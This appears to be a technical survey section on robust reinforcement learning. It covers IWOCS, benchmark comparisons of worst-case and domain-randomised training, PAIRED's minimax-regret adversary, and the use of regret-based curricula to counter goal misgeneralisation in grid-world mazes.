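Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, avoid training two learners at once. Their algorithm, Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), works as follows:

1. Pick a model and train an ordinary agent in it. Keep its estimates of $Q(s,a)$.
2. For each state and action, take the lowest estimate over all the models solved so far. The candidate policy chooses the action for which this lowest estimate is highest.
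3. Search the uncertainty set for the model in which the candidate policy does worst.
4. If the policy's return there matches the estimate, stop. Otherwise add that model to the list and repeat.

Each training run takes place in a fixed environment, so the learner's objective does not change during the run. A separate search for the worst model uses an evolutionary algorithm that can escape local minima.

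The second step is approximate because each estimate assumes that the agent will act optimally for that particular model from then on, which requires knowing the model. In the three-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose only $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ are possible. An agent that knows the model earns 4.74, or 3.84 if its first action is wrong, so the lowest estimate for each action is 3.84. But the candidate policy has no memory and takes the same action every time, so its worst-case return is 0. Adding the worst model to the list changes nothing because it is already there.

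That set is not sa-rectangular, which the argument behind the algorithm requires, but neither are the sets in the robot experiments. Zouitine and colleagues prove that the estimates converge, though not necessarily to the best worst-case return.

They compared IWOCS with published scores on 11 of the M2TD3 tasks. On their scale, 0 is the worst-case return of TD3 trained only on the default settings, and 1 is that of M2TD3. IWOCS averaged 1.88, domain randomisation 0.70 and RARL 0. Most of its lead comes from two tasks with the hopping robot, where IWOCS scored 6.34 and 4.64. It averaged 1.08 over the other nine tasks and did worse than M2TD3 on the two ant tasks.

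Some of the gain may not come from the max-min scheme. IWOCS used SAC as its base algorithm, while the other methods used TD3 or DDPG. It also used a policy trained by domain randomisation in states where none of its estimates had enough data.

### Later comparisons with randomised training

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) reran the methods under common conditions. It used five MuJoCo robots with three unknown settings each, built every method on TD3, and trained each one ten times for five million steps. Scores use the same scale as for IWOCS, with zero and one set separately for the worst case and the average.

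| Method | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| TD3 on the default settings | 0 | 0 |

M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return but a lower average return, as the theory predicts. RARL had a lower average return than an agent that ignored uncertainty. The results varied so much between training runs that the ranking of the methods is uncertain. On the humanoid stand-up task, the reported spread for M2TD3 was more than three times its lead over TD3.

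*Keep on Going* (2025) trained humanoid robots with either random disturbances or a learned attacker, using the same kinds and sizes of disturbance for both. Random disturbances lowered the success rate of a policy trained without the attacker, but had no effect on one trained against it. The paper concludes that they are not enough, because an attacker can find weaknesses that random disturbances rarely expose.

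*Fast and Robust* (2025) kept the random settings but changed which ones the agent practises on. Its method, PDTS, favours settings it predicts will be difficult, while keeping them varied. On a lunar lander game and two robot-arm tasks, it raised the average return over the hardest tenth of cases by more than 8% compared with ordinary training for the average, with a gain of 73% on the lunar lander. The objective, average return over the hardest cases, is called CVaR. It is easier to optimise than a minimum because it still averages over many cases.

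Results on a broader benchmark are less encouraging. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 60 tasks with disturbances to the agent's observations, its actions and the environment's response. Existing robust algorithms often fell short even when only one of these was disturbed. In one test, a language model chose the errors in a simulated ant's observations, and these lowered a standard algorithm's return more than uniform random noise did. Testing with random noise can therefore make a policy look safer than it is.

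*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) compared 17 robust algorithms across 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The robust algorithms did better than standard ones on average, but both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. The robust methods included domain randomisation, so their overall advantage does not show that training against an adversary is better than training on random settings.

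The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (November 2026) concludes that worst-case training helps when the target environment is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance needlessly. Domain randomisation has had notable successes on real hardware, including a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube after training on a gradually widening range of settings.

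### Unsolvable tasks and minimax regret

An adversary that controls more than a few masses and friction values can prevent the agent from learning. Suppose it designs mazes, and the agent gets a reward only for reaching the goal. The easiest way to keep the return low is to wall off the goal. Every policy then gets a return of 0, so the agent has no signal to learn from.

In 2020, Dennis and colleagues proposed rewarding the adversary for the agent's regret in a maze instead of for a low return. The table gives an invented example.

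| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal behind a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Long detour | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

An adversary trained to minimise return chooses the wall, while one trained to maximise regret chooses the detour, which the agent could learn to solve. Once the agent has learned it, the regret disappears and the adversary has to find another task. The tasks therefore tend to get harder as the agent improves.

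The best possible return is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, estimates it by training a second agent, the antagonist. Both agents attempt each maze, and the adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the first agent's return. The adversary and the antagonist are trained to widen this gap, and the first agent is trained to close it. If the maze is impossible, both agents get 0, so the adversary's reward is also 0.

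The estimate fails if a maze is solvable but neither agent can solve it yet. The measured regret is then 0, just as for an impossible maze, so the adversary gets no reward for building it. Training also requires three learners to converge instead of two. Even with a known model set, regret is harder to compute exactly than worst-case return.

Low regret also does not guarantee a high return. With policies A and B, the max-min mixture guarantees an expected return of 50, but the mixture that minimises worst-case regret guarantees only 35. The second mixture's worst-case regret is also 35, the lowest possible for a policy that cannot tell the models apart. If the agent has a regret of 20 in another model and could remove it completely, a regret-maximising adversary will still keep choosing the two original models, where the agent cannot lower its worst-case regret.

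### Goals that generalise wrongly

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies the regret objective to a different problem, goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes and returns lie between 0 and 1, the average return from going to the corner is at most 0.01 lower than from going to the cheese. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore produce either policy, and the corner policy can fail completely once the cheese is usually elsewhere.

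Minimax regret rules this out if the agent can see the maze. The best policy then has zero regret in every maze, so a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum has a regret of at most $\epsilon$ in each maze, and on average over any mixture of them. Maximising worst-case return does not rule it out, because if a single maze is unsolvable, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, including the one that always goes to the corner.

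In practice the adversary has to find the informative mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomisation with two later regret methods that work without an antagonist. The first, robust prioritised level replay, estimates the regret of randomly drawn mazes and trains on those with the highest estimates. The second, ACCEL, also makes small changes to these mazes. The researchers tested all three methods in grid worlds where the share of mazes that distinguish the two goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%.

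With the cheese in the corner, domain randomisation learned the right goal only when about 10% of the mazes distinguished the goals, while all the regret methods succeeded at 1%. When ACCEL had the exact best return for each maze, it was robust in all three types of maze, even at the lowest share of distinguishing mazes.

The results depended heavily on the regret estimate. The methods could not compute regret exactly, so they estimated it using the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a maze. In a harder task, the agent had to collect keys and open chests, and it rarely achieved a high return by chance in the mazes that mattered. The estimated regret in those mazes was too low, so the adversary chose the wrong mazes and ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation.

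Replay cannot help if no training maze distinguishes the goals. ACCEL could still succeed if its changes could create mazes that do, for example by moving the cheese. Even then, the reward has to be correct in these unusual cases. If the designer had mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching an empty corner, selecting mazes with high regret would train the mouse to pursue the wrong goal.
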